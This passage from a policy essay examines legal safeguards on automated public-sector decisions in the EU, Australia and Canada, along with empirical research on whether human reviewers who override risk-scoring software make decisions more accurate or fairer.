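### What the EU's AI Act will add

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, screening job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, examining asylum applications and helping judges apply the law. Developers of these systems must check their training data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Organisations that use them must appoint trained people to oversee them, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them.

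The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official sign the decision letter.

Regulators will be able to demand the documentation and the training data, and in some circumstances the source code. The expert in the loan case had similar access, but here she would have to work for a regulator to get it. An applicant's lawyer can't get it. Public bodies must register the high-risk systems they use in an EU database, but the entries for policing, migration and asylum go into a section that the public can't read.

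The minimum period for keeping logs is six months. CK's case lasted many times longer, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them before a court asked for them. Developers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but documentation alone can't be used to run a person's file through the system again.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. For the uses listed above, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities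 are in place before enforcement begins.

The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR does cover such programs, so any change to that article would matter.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that digital rights campaigners welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the changes to that article. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and that any line of the text could change until the two agree. Article 22 and both rulings remain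 in force for now.

### Australia's unfinished framework

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. The government consulted the public on one in late 2024 and was still developing it in 2026.

A narrower rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. Someone who receives a demand for money could learn from the policy that software might have been involved, but not why it produced the amount demanded.

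She could still go to a tribunal, and a language model could help her write the appeal. But Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. She may therefore wait longer for an answer.

### Canada's directive and its register

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has governed automated decisions in the federal government since 2019. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system, and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels, and the required safeguards increase with the level. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also calls for departments to notify the people affected, give them a meaningful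 explanation and provide a way to challenge the result.

In November 2025 the government added a public register of its AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 organisations, although the government has over 200 departments and agencies. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the data, and few explain how the department trains its staff to use the system or what errors to expect.

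The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. A traveller who suspects that the software flagged her can learn that it exists, but not whether an officer was free to ignore the flag.

Das and colleagues also searched the register for Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used since 2018 to summarise visa applications, and found no entry under that name. Lawyers have complained that officers rely on its summaries instead of reading the whole file. The department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions. That may be accurate, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's best evidence can still lead to a refusal. A register of automated decisions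 would therefore need to include tools based on how they affect a case, whether or not they are called AI.

Departments have published few assessments. Das and colleagues cite a count by researchers at Western University, who found a public assessment for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Departments didn't necessarily break the rules by not publishing assessments for the rest, because the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about people or businesses. Many of the government's systems translate documents or answer employees' questions. But an outsider can't tell from the register which of the remaining tools should have a public assessment.

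### A visa system with good paperwork

The immigration department published an assessment of the software that sorts visitor visa applications. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity. It can approve the eligibility of simple ones but cannot refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. Officers don't know the software's rules and never see its analysis, which should keep them from deferring to it.

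Canada's National Research Council reviewed the method. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can follow. The reviewers praised its transparency and endorsed retraining it every three months. They also recommended trying more complex types of model, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

The department chose an understandable model, had outsiders review it and published the review. Applicants still can't find out which facts about them the model uses or how it defines a complex case. The department reports that it tests for bias and keeps audit trails, a log of changes and a log of overrides, but it has not published many of these documents. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, and only nine ask for a long written answer.

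Reddit users tried to work out the criteria from each other's results. One said a friend had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times or wondered whether an American visa would speed things up.

These posts are thin evidence about the software. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts about Canadian immigration, but only about 5% of them, roughly 160, belonged to the groups they analysed. People who are refused or kept waiting are also more likely to post. Officers make all the refusals, so the unhelpful letter about the layover was a human failure to explain the decision. Publishing the whole decision tree would not have told the friend how much money the officer wanted to see.

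The software can nevertheless affect who gets refused. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one country as eligible and 200 of 1,000 from another, and officers refuse a quarter of the rest. Officers then refuse 100 people from the first country and 200 from the second. If officers would have accepted everyone the software approved, the software has only saved those people time. If officers would have refused some of those people, applicants from the second country are worse off because fewer of them avoid an officer's scrutiny. An outsider would need the approval figures by nationality to find out.

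The department rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". On Reddit, people waiting for decisions mentioned weddings and a job offer that would not stay open, and a pregnant woman wrote that she needed her parents' support. People harmed by delay cannot appeal, because no decision has been made yet.

### Trade secrets and gaming

One of the two main reasons companies and agencies withhold details is commercial. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must show the alleged secret to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case.

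This is much better than letting the company decide, but the customer may still have to argue about a document that only the judge has read. The judge may also need help to understand it, as the Vienna court did.

The other reason is that people might game the system, a concern that is much stronger for some criteria than for others. Benefits law already states the savings limit, and applicants are entitled to know it. A tax office that published the exact deductions that trigger an audit would tell cheats how much they can safely claim. It could still publish the kinds of data it uses and how often it wrongly flags people in each group, since neither helps anyone hide income. The sealed commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed would let the office prove later that it had not changed the criteria it kept secret.

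Keeping criteria secret does not reliably prevent gaming either. Das and colleagues warn that visa applicants who have to guess the criteria may present themselves strategically or misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to check and delays everyone. An applicant who knew how much money a four-hour layover required would have less reason to exaggerate.

### When a reviewer improves the result

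Both European laws and the Canadian directive rely on a person who can overrule the software. Under English law, an official with discretion should also remain willing to listen. Whether the reviewer makes decisions more accurate depends on how well she can tell the software's mistakes from its correct answers.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of a model's wrong decisions but also reverses 5% of the right ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases.

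| Model's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

The same reviewer helps the weakest model and harms the other two. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the share of mistakes she corrects and *w* the share of right decisions she spoils, review improves accuracy only when

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

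Her ratio is 40 / 5 = 8. The ratio must be above 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and above 49 for one that is right 98% of the time. As models improve, reviewers have to become much more selective to be useful.

The formula counts all mistakes equally. An agency could let reviewers change refusals into awards but not the reverse. All the new mistakes would then be undeserved awards, and a legislature might accept 49 of those to correct eight wrongful refusals.

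### What reviewers do

Officials differ widely in how often they overrule software. Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Kentucky's judges often departed from the recommendations that came with defendants' risk scores. If they had followed them, they would have released about 90% of defendants without requiring money, but they released about 29% on those terms at the first decision, as Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018).

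Neither figure is good or bad in itself. The Polish clerks may have had an excellent model or no time to think, and the Kentucky judges may have known things about defendants that the score left out.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether bail judges' overrides made decisions more accurate. They used differences between judges, as the New York bail study did, to deal with the missing information about jailed defendants. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked.

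*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. The paper also estimated that the risk score and a language model, each deciding alone, would have done worse than the judge.

People can be most useful when the software fails. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. The call workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had information from the call and the family's records, so they could recognise when a score made no sense. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary would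 be much less likely to notice the error.

People sometimes override an algorithm because they have different aims, and these overrides can look like errors. In Virginia, judges received scores predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges systematically gave young offenders shorter sentences than their scores suggested, despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If overrides were judged only by the number of new crimes, this leniency would count as a mistake, even though human review is supposed to protect such discretion.

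Overrides can also bring bias back. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) adds to the Kentucky findings that Narayanan describes. Judges were more likely to override the recommended leniency for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. In an online experiment for *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' risk with an algorithm's help. The algorithm's advice led them to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones.

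The automation bias that worries Citron is not inevitable. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, none of which found that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. In one, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants who took a similar test soon after the childcare benefits scandal did not behave this way. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

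### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that lawmakers have given reviewers a job that people generally cannot do. Some of the policies forbid fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. All assume that people can recognise when a model is wrong, but Green finds little evidence that they can.

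He thinks this makes the policies worse than useless. An agency can defend a doubtful system by pointing to the human who checks it, and then blame that person when it goes wrong. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives should then be able to reject the plan.

The Pennsylvania hotline and the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm are exceptions to his claim about what people can do. But his proposal still holds, because it would require an agency to find out whether its own reviewers are exceptions too. Amsterdam tested its model in roughly this way when it ran a pilot, but few agencies have tested the people who are supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

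Defenders of human review can reply that software at least makes it visible when reviewers use their discretion. When a caseworker overrules a model, the file contains the model's recommendation, the caseworker's different decision and perhaps a reason, while a caseworker who decides alone leaves only a decision. Suppose a model recommends refusing 600 men and 600 women with similar scores, and caseworkers overrule it for 90 of the men and 45 of the women. An auditor can see that they overruled it twice as often for men. The files might contain a good explanation for the difference, so she could have other caseworkers decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the earlier results.

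An agency can also test its reviewers by planting mistakes, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fictitious weapons. If reviewers catch only 12 of 50 deliberately wrong recommendations, the agency knows that review stops about a quarter of such errors. To keep the planted mistakes from affecting real cases, it would have to use closed files or check the results before anyone receives a letter.

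This reply is sound, but it depends on access to the log. Canada's visa department logs overrides but has not published the records. Its officers never see the software's analysis, which protects their independence but prevents them from noticing flaws in that analysis.

### Which objections the law answers

The devices help some of the four positions much more than others.

| Device | Algorithms are easier to examine | Officials are inconsistent | Institutions must answer | Systems entrench rules |
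|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and the two rulings | Explains one result, with no right to run tests | Does not address it | Gives a right to reasons, and often to contest the decision | Lets a person argue for an exception |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Gives regulators data and documents | Checks the software but not the staff | Gives an explanation even if an official signed | Requires monitoring but sets no expiry date |
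| Canadian directive | Requires published assessments, though few exist | Does not address it | Requires notice, reasons and a way to appeal | Requires reviews of the system |
| Human review | Can leave a record of overrides | Can bring the variation back | Provides someone to hear an argument | Can reveal a bad rule if someone studies the exceptions |

People who think institutions must answer for decisions have gained the most, at least formally. Kleinberg and colleagues asked for stored data and models that a plaintiff's expert could experiment with, but the AI Act will give similar access only to regulators. Crootof and others worry about entrenchment, but none of these rules has a sunset clause.

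These rules include almost nothing that Kahneman and his co-authors recommend. None of them requires an agency to give the same file to several officials and compare their answers. A welfare office that adopts a high-risk system will have to check it for bias and keep its logs, but if it abandons the system and returns to its caseworkers, as Amsterdam did, those duties no longer apply. The easiest way to comply may therefore be to leave decisions to officials whose judgments nobody tests.
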